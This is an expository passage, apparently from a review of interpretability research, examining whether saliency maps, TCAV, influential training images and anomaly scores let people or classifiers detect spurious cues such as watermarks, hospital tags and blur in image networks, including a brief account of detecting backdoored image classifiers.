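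The saliency maps barely reflected this difference. Clark and colleagues divided the average saliency in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image, so a ratio of 1 means no emphasis. Adding a watermark to a picture raised this ratio substantially in all three conditions, including in networks trained without watermarks. The watermark's presence in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the ratio, while the training condition explained at most 3%. This held for all five methods, including integrated gradients and two versions of LRP. An edge filter, which uses no information from any network, produced similar maps.

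This emphasis on the watermark is not necessarily a false alarm for the networks trained with evenly distributed watermarks, because a translucent watermark can cover part of the animal and a network may use the watermark's pixels to correct for it. Networks trained without watermarks cannot have learned this correction. For them, a better clue to the cause is that the watermark received much less saliency when bright pixels had small numerical values instead of large ones.

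This does not necessarily contradict the ball experiment, in which the reference networks' maps gave the ball only 0.05 to 0.1 of the saliency. Clark and colleagues' ratio is the mass accuracy divided by the area's share of the image. If the enlarged box around the ball covers 2% of the image, a mass accuracy of 0.05 to 0.1 corresponds to a ratio of 2.5 to 5, which is a clear emphasis. If the box covers 10%, the ratio is only 0.5 to 1, which is no emphasis.

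The rise to between 0.3 and 0.8 in the biased networks is still a real difference between the two experiments. One possible reason is that the ball was a stronger cue, since every cat had one and no dog did, whereas the watermark identified the class correctly only 80% of the time. Another is that a ball has weaker edges than printed text. The experiments also used different networks and image processing, so we cannot tell from them which difference made the ball experiment succeed.

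## Hospital tags, stripes and blur: when the user does not know the cue

Schaaf and colleagues could measure how much saliency fell on the ball because they knew the ball was the cue. Someone inspecting an unfamiliar network usually doesn't know the cue. Adebayo and colleagues imagine an engineer who receives a finished network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. The network relies on a hospital tag in the images, and nobody has told her about the tag. To find out whether saliency maps would help her, the team compared the maps of biased and reference networks and ran a study with 200 participants.

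### Three cues in X-rays and dog photographs

The cues are a text tag with the letters MGH, a pair of vertical stripes and a blur over the background. Each changes a known part of the image, so the saliency map expected for a network that relies on it is easy to draw. Adebayo and colleagues call the tag and the stripes visible and the blur non-visible. The background of a hand X-ray is mostly dark and uniform, so few people would notice a blur there.

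They planted the cues in three datasets. The first has 12,282 training X-rays of hands, which a network sorts into five stages of development, from infancy to after puberty. The second has 5,778 training images, which a network grades for knee arthritis in five steps. The third is for recognising ten breeds of dog. Each cue goes with a single class, such as the pre-puberty hands. For each condition, they trained five networks from different random starts and averaged the results, so their figures depend less on chance variation in one training run than Schaaf and colleagues' do.

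The spurious score determines which networks enter the comparison. Suppose a network classifies 180 of 200 untagged hand images as something other than pre-puberty. If adding the tag changes 160 of those 180 predictions to pre-puberty, the score is $160/180 \approx 0.89$, which is above 0.85, so the network counts as biased. If the tag changes only nine of them, the score is 0.05, and the network can serve as a reference if it also stays below 0.1 for the other cues and classes.

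### Four comparisons between maps

Adebayo and colleagues derive four measures from the two kinds of network and the two kinds of image. K-SSD stands for "known spurious signal detection", CCM for "cause-for-concern measure" and FAM for "false alarm measure". FAM-GT is a variant of FAM that uses the ground truth, a map that marks only the cue.

| Measure | One map | The map it is compared with | Meaning of a high value |
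|---|---|---|---|
| K-SSD | Biased network, image with the cue | Ground truth | The method marks a cue that the network uses |
| CCM | Biased network, image without the cue | Reference network, same image | Nothing in the map hints at the bias |
| FAM | Reference network, image with the cue | Biased network, same image | The maps look alike although only one network uses the cue |
| FAM-GT | Reference network, image with the cue | Ground truth | The method marks a cue that the network ignores |

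A good method should therefore score high on K-SSD and low on the other three. All four use the structural similarity index (SSIM), a common measure of how alike two pictures look. For a small window of two maps $a$ and $b$, its standard form is

$$\text{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+c_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)}$$

where $\mu$ is the average value in the window, $\sigma^2$ the variance and $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance of the two maps. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. The average over all windows is 1 for identical maps. As a rule of thumb, Adebayo and colleagues take 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They justify these bands by the scores of unrelated images, which were below 0.00023 for random noise and below 0.005 for natural pictures.

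SSIM is poorly suited to small cues. It equals 1 in any window where both maps are completely black, and the ground truth is black everywhere except on the cue. If the tag touches 5% of the windows, an entirely black map scores about 0.95 against the ground truth even though it marks nothing. The level of K-SSD or FAM-GT alone is therefore a poor guide to how strongly a map marks the tag. Other researchers have also objected that these measures fail to identify random maps.

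FAM is ambiguous in a different way. Two networks' maps can look alike either because both highlight the tag, which is a false alarm for the reference network, or because neither does, which means the method missed the bias.

### Guided backpropagation finds the tag everywhere

The table gives the results for the tag. The fifth column subtracts FAM-GT from K-SSD.

| Task | Method | K-SSD | FAM-GT | Difference | FAM | CCM |
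|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | Vanilla gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| | SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| | Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Knee | Vanilla gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| | SmoothGrad | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
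| | Guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Dog breeds | Vanilla gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 | −0.05 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| | SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| | Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Guided backpropagation has both the highest K-SSD and the highest FAM-GT in all three tasks, so K-SSD alone is not enough to choose a method. Yang and Kim had already seen the outline of a dog persist in its maps after the dog stopped mattering to the network. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier findings that methods which pass only positive signals backwards are insensitive to the parameters in a network's upper layers. Such a method can show a tag sharply whether or not the network uses it.

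FAM-GT is above 0.4 throughout, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that all four methods also mark the tag on networks that ignore it. Shared black areas raise the score, so values above 0.4 are weak evidence for that conclusion. The difference between K-SSD and FAM-GT is more informative, because both use the same ground truth and the effect of the black areas should largely cancel. On bone age, the biased networks' maps are closer to the ground truth by 0.09 to 0.21. On dog breeds, the gap almost disappears, and with the vanilla gradient the reference networks' maps look more like a lone tag than the biased networks' maps do. The standard errors for that comparison are about 0.01, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

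Novelty may be part of the reason. Clark and colleagues found that watermarks received the most saliency in networks that had never seen one in training, more than in networks that had learned to rely on them. If the reference networks for dog breeds had never seen a tag either, the tag's novelty could have raised their FAM-GT. A better reference would be a network trained with tags spread evenly across all breeds.

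### Could the engineer notice anything without the tag?

CCM simulates the case where an engineer has only images without the cue. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from it that the methods do not reveal the tag or the stripes to a user who doesn't know about them. The high CCM values for guided backpropagation support this conclusion. For the other three methods, CCM lies between 0.32 and 0.42, in or just above the range that Adebayo and colleagues classify as weak similarity, so the biased network's maps look quite different from the reference network's even on images without the tag.

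But the engineer has only one network. She sees a speckled map of a knee and has no second map to compare it with, so she can't tell that the speckles should be elsewhere. CCM measures the difference between two maps, but she would have to notice something suspicious in a single map.

Even with a reference network, she could not interpret a similarity of 0.35 without knowing how much the maps from two unbiased networks differ. If two reference networks, trained on the same data from different random starts, produced maps with a similarity of 0.80, a drop to 0.35 would be a strong sign that something was wrong with the third network. If they also scored 0.35, she could infer nothing about the tag from that score. The near-zero scores of unrelated pictures are not a suitable baseline, since any two maps of the same knee have the knee in common. Adebayo and colleagues had five networks per condition,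 so they could have compared reference networks with each other, but their tables do not include this comparison. It could also change the verdict on guided backpropagation, because a CCM of 0.75 would be low if two reference networks scored 0.95.

Even a reliable difference between the maps would help only if it showed the user where to look. In the watermark experiment of Clark and colleagues, the watermark always occupied the same place, so its absence from that place was informative too. On images without the watermark, the maps of networks trained with and without the bias all gave that area about as much saliency as the average for the whole image. The differences between training conditions were almost impossible to see, so a user would have had no reason to look at that area.

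If the engineer's images have labels, she can learn more from the predictions. A network that relies on the tag to recognise pre-puberty hands might fail on many untagged ones, as Google PAIR's watermark network did on cats without a watermark. A sharp drop in accuracy confined to one class would be a clear warning, but she could not tell from it what was missing.

CCM also covers only one way of not knowing the cue. If the engineer can get images from the source of the training data, some of them will contain the tag, even if she has never thought about it. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing the map for the class that goes with the suspected cue. She may well see that map without suspecting the tag, because people normally ask for the map of the predicted class, and a strongly biased network will usually assign a tagged image to the class that goes with the tag. A study with people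 would be needed to test whether she then recognises the tag as a problem.

### Cues that are properties instead of objects

The saliency methods detected the blur less well than the tag, even when its location was known. Across all tasks and methods, K-SSD was between 0.47 and 0.88 for the tag and between 0.13 and 0.35 for the blur. FAM was higher than K-SSD in every case, so the biased networks' maps resembled those of the reference networks more than the ground truth. Here the high FAM probably reflects a bias that the methods missed.

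The size of this failure is uncertain. Adebayo and colleagues appear to report the same comparison with the ground truth in another bone age table, under a different abbreviation, but the values for blur there are 0.70, 0.84, 0.49 and 0.92 instead of 0.21, 0.20, 0.19 and 0.13. The two tables roughly agree for the tag. SSIM may also be too strict here, because the ground truth for blur is a large uniform area, and a speckled map would look unlike it even if all the specks lay in the background.

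In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues avoid both SSIM and the doubt about whether the network also uses the object. They work with pairs of bird species that are easily confused, such as two kinds of tern. First they reassign the labels, keeping each one with probability $r$ and switching it otherwise. A network that looks only at the bird can then expect an accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. Next they add a cue to all the images with one of the two new labels. At $r = 0.5$ the bird is useless, so any network that clearly beats guessing must use the cue. With 200 test images, the probability of reaching 95% accuracy by guessing is

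$$\sum_{n=190}^{200}\binom{200}{n}\,0.5^{200} < 10^{-40}$$

The correct map for such a network has nearly all its saliency in the area where the cue can appear. Zhou and colleagues measure the share of saliency that falls there, a measure similar to relevance mass accuracy in the ball experiment. They trained 100 networks with five kinds of cue: a watermark, a blur around the edges, a darker centre, a stripe of shifted colours and a stripe of random pixels. Of these, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy and qualified for the test.

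They compared the vanilla gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM with LIME and SHAP. LIME divides the image into segments and fits a linear model that predicts the network's output from which segments are present. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a joint result among its contributors. No method came consistently close to a share of 100%. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its saliency in areas that covered 40% of the image, where random maps would have placed 40%. Its success depended heavily on the kind of cue. The watermark was also easier to detect when it was present than when its absence decided the prediction.

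To isolate the effect of a cue's visibility to people, Zhou and colleagues varied the strength of each cue while keeping its area fixed. The watermark's letters, for example, ranged from 7 to 15 pixels in height, and the noise replaced between 2% and 10% of the pixels in its stripe. SHAP marked larger watermarks more strongly, but no other combination of method and cue showed a consistent rise with visibility. The type of cue mattered more than its strength. Adebayo and colleagues draw a slightly different conclusion from the same work, that saliency methods fail on cues people cannot see.

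Most biased networks use the object as well as the cue, and Zhou and colleagues also work out how much saliency each should receive in that case. For a perfectly accurate network, the Shapley rule gives the cue its average gain in accuracy over two orders of adding information. If the cue comes first, accuracy rises from 0.5 to 1. If the bird comes first, it alone yields an accuracy of at most $r$, so the cue adds at least $1-r$. The total gain to be divided is 0.5, and the cue's share is therefore

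$$\frac{\tfrac12\,[\,0.5+(1-r)\,]}{0.5}=1.5-r \quad\text{or more}$$

If each original label is kept with probability 0.8, at least 70% of the saliency should be on the cue. In another 120 networks, the share of SHAP saliency on the watermark decreased as $r$ increased, as it should. The vanilla gradient showed this pattern only on images that contained the watermark. The maps did not show it for the other kinds of cue.

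A change in brightness is even harder to locate than a blur because it affects the whole picture. Clark and colleagues darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures in one training set. Networks trained on it ranked animals and vehicles correctly in 97% of pairs on similar images, but in only 64% when brightness carried no information about the class. To look for this bias, the researchers separated each image into hue, lightness and saturation and measured the share of saliency on lightness. With four of the five methods, that share depended on how bright the test image was and hardly at all on what the network had learned. The exception was deconvolution, a method closely related to guided backpropagation. It gave more saliency to lightness when the image was darker or brighter than normal, but only in the biased networks.

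Most users would never see that comparison, because they look at a single heatmap over the picture. Even if the map correctly marked the background of a blurred photograph, they could not tell whether the network relied on the grass, the colour or the blur. The problem also arises with cues that nobody planted, since networks can exploit traces of the imaging process that people do not notice, as *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) points out for medical images.

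Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before inspecting the network of interest, developers train networks that are certain to use a known feature and check whether their chosen method marks it. The engineer could learn this way whether her method can find tags or blurs in principle, but she would first have to think of testing for them.

### Two hundred judgements of a dog classifier

In the user study by Adebayo and colleagues, participants judged networks that recognise dog breeds. They rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend a network for deployment, and gave their reasons. Only one of the two groups learned beforehand that the network might rely on irrelevant signals. Of the 200 participants, 51 were machine-learning researchers or practitioners and 52 were unfamiliar with the field.

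Some participants saw only the network's predictions. Others also saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores or the training images that had most influenced a prediction. To rank those images, the method estimates how much the error on a test picture would change if each training image counted for more. The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Uninformed, reference network | Uninformed, biased network | Informed, reference network | Informed, biased network |
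|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the TCAV users who knew about the cue rejected the biased network, giving it a median rating of 2. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations works for people who do not know about the cue.

SmoothGrad's maps seem to have raised some doubt about the biased network, though too little for people to reject it. Uninformed participants gave that network a 3 with the maps and a 4 without any explanation, a statistically significant difference. The maps did not simply make people more cautious, because the reference network still received a 4. The training images led to a 3 for both networks, so they did not help people tell the two apart.

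Telling SmoothGrad users about possible irrelevant signals did not lower their median for the biased network any further. TCAV may have had an advantage because its users see a score for a named concept. A high score for "tag" needs little interpretation, whereas a user reading a heatmap has to notice the tag, name it and decide that it should not matter. But someone must first choose the tag as a concept to test. In the bone-age networks, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when they were tested for, but its scores for medically relevant concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, did not differ significantly between biased and reference networks. Adebayo and colleagues also tried finding concepts automatically by cutting images into segments, but this isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

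Medians on a five-point scale are crude evidence. SmoothGrad also had a statistically significant effect on uninformed participants' ratings of the reference network, even though the median was 4 with and without the maps. The ratings also mix two judgements, since a participant could notice the tag and still think the network good enough to use. Informed participants who saw no explanation rated the biased network higher than the reference network, which suggests that the ratings are quite noisy.

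A further control, using a map computed from the image alone, would help to interpret the SmoothGrad result. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment on telling wolves from a similar-looking class in which one group received explanations, one received none and one received such a map. The map marks whatever stands out in the picture and contains no information about the network. If it made people as suspicious of the biased dog classifier as SmoothGrad did, the effect would come from highlighting a conspicuous tag, not from anything SmoothGrad had extracted from the network.

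### Later attempts to find a bias nobody has named

In a more recent study, *Do explanations expose bias?* (2025), Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues had 40 participants compare maps from face-recognition networks, which gave them the reference that the engineer lacks. The researchers trained a fair network on balanced synthetic faces and two biased ones on data that showed either light-skinned or dark-skinned faces only from the front. No map can mark the missing side views, so participants had to infer the bias from differences in how the networks processed a face.

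*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a systematic review of studies with saliency maps, found that the maps helped more often in tasks about the AI system than in tasks about the image. This is mildly encouraging, because looking for a bias is a task about the system. The review also found that the properties of the explanations had surprisingly little effect on people's performance, so a better saliency method alone probably would not solve the engineer's problem.

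She could also let a program look for patterns in many maps at once. *Ensuring medical AI safety* does this for a network that recognises skin cancer, computing maps with layer-wise relevance propagation and grouping similar ones. Some of the unusual groups consisted of images in which the microscope had left a black circle around the lesion. Nobody has to suspect the circle beforehand to find it this way. The approach works best for cues with a consistent position or shape, so a blur would probably be harder to find. The groups depended less on position when they were based on the importance of the network's internal features.

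*DEXTER* (2025) generates pictures of the features a network uses to recognize a class, instead of heatmaps. For the class "dog sled", none of one network's five most important features included a sled. Such a result can surprise a user who has neither an image containing the cue nor a hypothesis about it.

Both approaches leave the final judgement to a person, and *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) notes that methods which cluster maps or propose candidate biases often need manual validation. *When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026) gives a reason to worry about this step. The study showed 59 people pictures of trespassers near railway tracks, with a simulated AI system's verdict on whether the situation was dangerous. Five more pictures illustrated what the system had supposedly used. If all five had the same background as the original, the system was relying on the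 background, which was irrelevant to the danger.

Participants had heard in the instructions that too much similarity could mean the system would fail on other images. They still rated the system 55.0 out of 100 when the background stayed the same and 53.6 when it varied, which was not a statistically significant difference. Only 5 of the 59 clearly preferred varied backgrounds, while 14 preferred identical ones. When the five pictures differed in how close the person was to the tracks, which does affect danger, participants even gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same.

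The participants were novices judging a simulated system, and they saw example pictures instead of saliency maps. Müller and Klausing suspect that the participants rated how relevant each feature was to danger and ignored the background because it was irrelevant. An engineer who read a heatmap the same way would see the knee highlighted and ignore the bright patch on the tag.

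## Many networks instead of two: can a classifier tell biased from unbiased by the maps?

When a person overlooks a cue in a heatmap, the map may contain no trace of it, or the trace may be too faint to see. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes these possibilities by replacing the person with a trained classifier, which receives a saliency map and predicts whether the network behind it is biased. If the classifier succeeds on networks it wasn't trained on, the maps contain information about the bias, whether or not people can see it. Training the classifier requires maps from many networks, because a single biased and unbiased pair also differs in ways unrelated to the cue.

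### Differences that come from the training run

A network starts with random weights and usually sees its training images in random order. Two networks trained on the same data therefore end up different, even if they are equally accurate. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in their initial weights, only in the order of the data or only in dropout, the random switching-off of units during training. In one pool trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, only the initial weights varied, and accuracy averaged 86.7% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points.

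Apicella and colleagues then took pairs of networks that predicted the same class for an image and measured how many of the highest-ranked pixels their saliency maps shared. They conclude that networks with similar accuracy may rely on different features, but caution that a low overlap doesn't prove that they do. They also cite *Agree to Disagree* (2021), which found that integrated gradients and SHAP maps could change considerably with the initial weights and the order of the training data. Giving both networks the same initial weights would therefore not remove all of this variation, because the order of the data could still change the maps.

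Some saliency methods add randomness of their own. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) separates this randomness from that of training, using tabular data. It repeats the explanation for a fixed network, then retrains the network with a fixed explanation procedure. Retraining generally changed the explanations more on the smaller datasets, but repeating the explanation changed them more on two larger ones.

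Suppose the saliency in the corner where a tag usually appears is normally distributed, with an average of 0.30 among reference networks and 0.40 among biased ones, and a standard deviation of 0.10 in both groups. If we pick one network from each group, the reference network will have the higher value 24% of the time, in which case we would conclude that the bias lowers the saliency. With 100 networks in each group, the difference between the averages would be unmistakable.

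But more networks don't make a single map easier to judge. In this example, the best rule is to call a network biased if its value is above 0.35, and it is right only 69% of the time, however precisely we know the averages. Cardozo and colleagues' score measures this accuracy, which matters to someone who has one network to inspect.

### Two hundred networks for each cue

Cardozo and colleagues used reduced versions of two computer-generated image datasets. dSprites contains flat shapes such as hearts and ovals, and 3dshapes contains solid objects in a simple room. The networks had to recognise the shape. One class carried a planted cue, which was a small square in the top left corner, a vertical stripe nine pixels from the left edge, or random noise on every pixel.

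For each cue, they trained 100 biased and 100 reference networks from different initial weights on 80% of the images. They then computed maps for 70 networks of each kind on another 14% of the images, pairing each image with a randomly chosen network, and trained the classifier to tell the two groups apart. They tested it on maps from the remaining 30 networks of each kind and the last 6% of the images. The score, EDS, is the share of test maps that the classifier assigns to the correct group, so guessing gives about 0.5.

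Holding out whole networks is essential. If the classifier had learned from only one biased and one reference network, it could have recognised each by some quirk of its maps, and it could probably have separated two reference networks the same way. A quirk of one training run does not help it classify 60 new networks.

The same procedure works for other kinds of explanation. Cardozo and colleagues tested it on integrated gradients, which is a saliency method, and on two others. One finds the training images that most influenced a prediction. The other, concept extraction, uses a network's internal activations to predict properties such as the shape or the presence of the cue. The classifier's accuracy has the same meaning for heatmaps and lists of training images, which SSIM cannot compare with each other.

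### Why the score is an accuracy

The idea comes from information theory. Let $P_b$ be the distribution of maps from biased networks, $P_r$ the distribution of maps from reference networks and $M$ an equal mixture of the two. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart they are:

$$D_{\text{JS}}(P_b,P_r)=\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(P_b\,\Vert\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(P_r\,\Vert\,M)$$

It is 0 bits if the distributions are identical and 1 bit if they do not overlap at all. A classifier that outputs the probability $q(y\mid x)$ that map $x$ belongs to group $y$ has an average cross-entropy loss of

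$$\ell = 1 - D_{\text{JS}}(P_b,P_r) + \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\Vert\,q(y\mid x)\big)\big]$$

where $p$ is the true probability. The last term is the cost of the classifier's own errors in estimating that probability. If it is close to zero, one minus the loss gives the divergence.

Suppose there are only two possible maps, A and B. Biased networks produce A 75% of the time, and reference networks produce B 75% of the time. When the best possible classifier sees A, it assigns a probability of 0.75 to the network being biased. Its loss is 0.81 bits, which gives the correct divergence of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits. Now suppose another classifier makes the same choices but assigns them a probability of 0.99. Its loss is 1.67 bits, so the estimated divergence is 1 − 1.67 = −0.67 bits, even though a divergence can't be negative.

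Cardozo and colleagues found that their classifiers were rarely good enough for the last term to vanish, and since the loss has no upper limit, they report accuracy instead. In the example, both classifiers are right 75% of the time. However, an imperfect classifier's accuracy understates how well the best possible classifier could do. An accuracy near 0.5 may mean that the maps contain no information about the bias, or that the classifier failed to find it.

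### Artificial maps with a known answer

To check the score, Cardozo and colleagues built artificial saliency maps for a task with hearts and ovals and a stripe as the cue. In the ideal version, the reference network's map always marks the shape. The biased network's map marks the stripe or, if the class normally has a stripe but the image lacks it, the place where the stripe should be. For images of the other class without a stripe, both networks' maps mark the shape and are indistinguishable. The noisy version adds noise to these maps, and the random version contains only noise.

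| Artificial saliency maps | EDS | K-SSD | CCM | FAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.823 | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.990 |
| Noisy | 0.702 | 0.970 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| Random | 0.512 | 0.965 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

For random maps, EDS falls to chance, as it should, but the three measures of Adebayo and colleagues barely change. K-SSD, the similarity between a biased network's map and one that marks only the cue, is still 0.965 for pure noise, but in Adebayo and colleagues' own control, random noise had a similarity close to zero. The scale of the map values may explain the difference. If they are small compared with the constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ in SSIM, the constants dominate the formula and almost any two maps appear alike.

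The artificial explanations also show that K-SSD is hard to compare between kinds of explanation. Random explanations get a K-SSD of 0.000 for influential training images, but for concept extraction the ideal explanations get 0.000, because the similarity there is a negative distance.

The classifier fell short of the best possible accuracy even on the ideal maps. A perfect classifier would be right every time for three of the four kinds of image and half the time for the fourth, which gives an accuracy of 0.875 if all four are equally common. The actual classifier scored 0.823. These were noiseless maps of a simple stripe, and the shortfall could be larger for real maps.

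### Results for hearts, ovals and solid shapes

The table gives the accuracies for real explanations on dSprites. "Cue class" is the shape that went with the cue in training.

| Explanation and cue | All images | Cue class, with cue | Cue class, without cue | Other classes, with cue | Other classes, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps, square | 0.799 | 0.902 | 0.837 | 0.916 | 0.590 |
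| Saliency maps, stripe | 0.831 | 0.958 | 0.901 | 0.870 | 0.689 |
| Saliency maps, noise | 0.717 | 0.872 | 0.857 | 0.682 | 0.610 |
| Influential images, square | 0.887 | 0.891 | 0.937 | 0.887 | 0.860 |
| Influential images, stripe | 0.881 | 0.909 | 0.892 | 0.913 | 0.829 |
| Influential images, noise | 0.795 | 0.890 | 0.884 | 0.796 | 0.707 |
| Concept extraction, square | 0.715 | 0.827 | 0.645 | 0.831 | 0.578 |
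| Concept extraction, stripe | 0.707 | 0.788 | 0.618 | 0.815 | 0.596 |
| Concept extraction, noise | 0.744 | 0.863 | 0.650 | 0.808 | 0.652 |

The saliency maps were most informative when the image contained the cue, but they also worked well for images of the cue class that lacked it. Because the square or stripe always occupies the same place, a map can mark that place even when the cue is missing. For images of other classes without the cue, accuracy dropped to between 0.59 and 0.69. Influential training images worked better here, with an accuracy of 0.860 for the square, since they can include pictures with the cue even when the test image has none.

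Noise was the hardest cue for saliency maps, much as blur was in Adebayo and colleagues' X-rays, because it covers the whole image and leaves no particular region to highlight. For noise on dSprites, concept extraction scored slightly higher than the saliency maps, although Cardozo and colleagues describe it as consistently the weakest kind of explanation. The 95% confidence intervals extend up to 0.04 on either side of the scores, so the two are about equal.

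The order changed on 3dshapes, where the saliency maps scored highest, with 1.00 for the square, 0.996 for the stripe and 0.987 for noise. Influential images scored 0.675, 0.867 and 0.703, and concept extraction ranged from 0.569 to 0.720. The experiments therefore don't establish that one kind of explanation is generally more informative than another.

The classifier separated the 3dshapes saliency maps well even though, by the older measure, they were quite similar for images without the cue. Their CCM lay between 0.81 and 0.85, which Adebayo and colleagues would count as a failure to reveal the bias. A small difference is enough for the classifier if it appears in the maps of every biased network and no reference network, but SSIM compares only two maps and cannot show whether a difference is that consistent.

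### What the classifier may have used

The most surprising scores are for 3dshapes images from the other classes without the cue, where the classifier was right at least 98% of the time. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these maps that a person could use to tell biased networks from unbiased ones. They suggest that a bias can also change the features a network extracts for unrelated classes. Another possibility is that the maps faintly mark the empty corner, because a missing square is evidence for the other shapes.

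The classifier might also tell biased networks from unbiased ones without using the location of the saliency. The total saliency of an integrated gradients map depends on the class score, so if biased networks tend to have higher or lower class scores, the classifier can use this total unless the maps are rescaled. A second classifier trained only on the class scores would test this. If it did equally well, the maps would add no information about bias beyond what is in the class scores.

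The classifier might also detect exposure to the cue in training instead of reliance on it. Networks that have seen noisy images might have smoother maps even if the noise was equally common in every class. Checking this requires a control like the networks Clark and colleagues trained with evenly distributed watermarks. If the classifier assigned the maps of such networks to the biased group, it would be responding to exposure.

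Clark and colleagues found that the training condition explained at most 3% of the variation in how strongly maps emphasised a watermark. This is compatible with classifier accuracies of 80% and more, because the 3% figure concerns only the watermark's area, while a classifier can combine differences from anywhere in the map.

### Information that people may not see

Adebayo and colleagues concluded from their user study that saliency maps do not help people who don't know the cue. Cardozo and colleagues' results are compatible with this if the maps contain information about bias in a form that people cannot read. Cardozo and colleagues recommend looking for ways to extract this information and make it visible. For example, people in the user study who saw influential training images gave the biased and reference networks the same median rating, yet these images were the most informative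 kind of explanation for the classifier on dSprites.

The comparison between people and the classifier is unfair, however, because the classifier learned from the labelled maps of 140 networks for each cue, while participants in the user study judged dog photographs without such training. Cardozo and colleagues did not test people, but someone who had studied labelled maps of 70 biased and 70 reference networks might also learn to notice an emphasised corner, at least when the cue has a fixed place.

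The labels are also the main obstacle to using the method in practice. To train the classifier, the engineer with the knee X-rays would need many networks that rely on the hospital tag, and she could only produce them if she already suspected the tag. In that case, it would be much easier to add the tag to some images and see whether the predictions change.

Cardozo and colleagues trained and tested the classifier on networks with the same cue, so it could learn what that bias does to a map. They describe the cue as unknown because nobody tells the classifier where it is or what it looks like. A harder test would be to train the classifier on networks biased towards the square and the stripe, and test it on networks biased towards noise. If it still worked, an auditor could train it on planted cues and then use it to look for a bias that nobody had anticipated.

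### One suspicious network among twelve normal ones

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, avoid the need for labelled biased networks. They ask only whether a network's maps are unusual compared with those of normal networks. As a reference, they trained 12 networks with the ResNet-50 architecture on ImageNet, which differed only in the random seed. If $z$ is the tested network's map for an image, $z_1,\dots,z_n$ are the reference networks' maps and $d$ is a distance between maps, the anomaly score is

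$$A=\frac{\frac1n\sum_{i} d(z,z_i)}{\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(z_i,z_j)}$$

The score's denominator is the average distance between two normal networks, a baseline missing from Adebayo and colleagues' comparison. A score of 1 means the tested network differs from the normal ones no more than they differ from each other.

Denain and Steinhardt measured the distance with LPIPS, which compares pictures by the features an image-recognition network extracts and agrees well with human judgements of similarity. They averaged the score over 50 ordinary ImageNet photographs and counted a network as detected if its average exceeded that of all 12 normal networks. By chance alone, a thirteenth normal network would do so about one time in 13, provided each network is compared only with the others.

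They tested 24 abnormal networks. Four of these had a context bias in the sense used here, because the number of the correct class was printed in the bottom right corner of 10%, 30%, 50% or all of their training images. Six had a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the network predict a class chosen by an attacker. For the rest of the less conspicuous cases, training had used photographs with blurred faces or left out one class. The table shows how many networks each method detected:

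| Method | Printed numbers (4) | Backdoors (6) | Blurred faces (1) | Missing class (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Caricatures | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Caricatures are generated pictures of what a layer of the network responds to in an image, so they are not saliency maps.

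Integrated gradients detected all four networks that had learned from printed numbers, although none of the 50 photographs contained printed numbers. This supports Cardozo and colleagues' finding that integrated gradients maps can contain traces of a bias even when the cue is absent. Denain and Steinhardt got the same result when they computed the distance with two other networks. But four networks are a small sample, and integrated gradients missed five of the six backdoors.

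Denain and Steinhardt also tested whether the anomaly score is higher for images that contain the cue. For each abnormal network, they mixed 40 ordinary images with 40 that had the trigger or the printed number, and computed the probability that a random image with the cue scored higher than a random ordinary one. With triggers, this probability was at least 94% for every saliency method. Integrated gradients could hardly reveal a backdoor from ordinary photographs, but its maps were very unusual when the image contained the trigger. The engineer without tagged X-rays has only images without the cue to work with.

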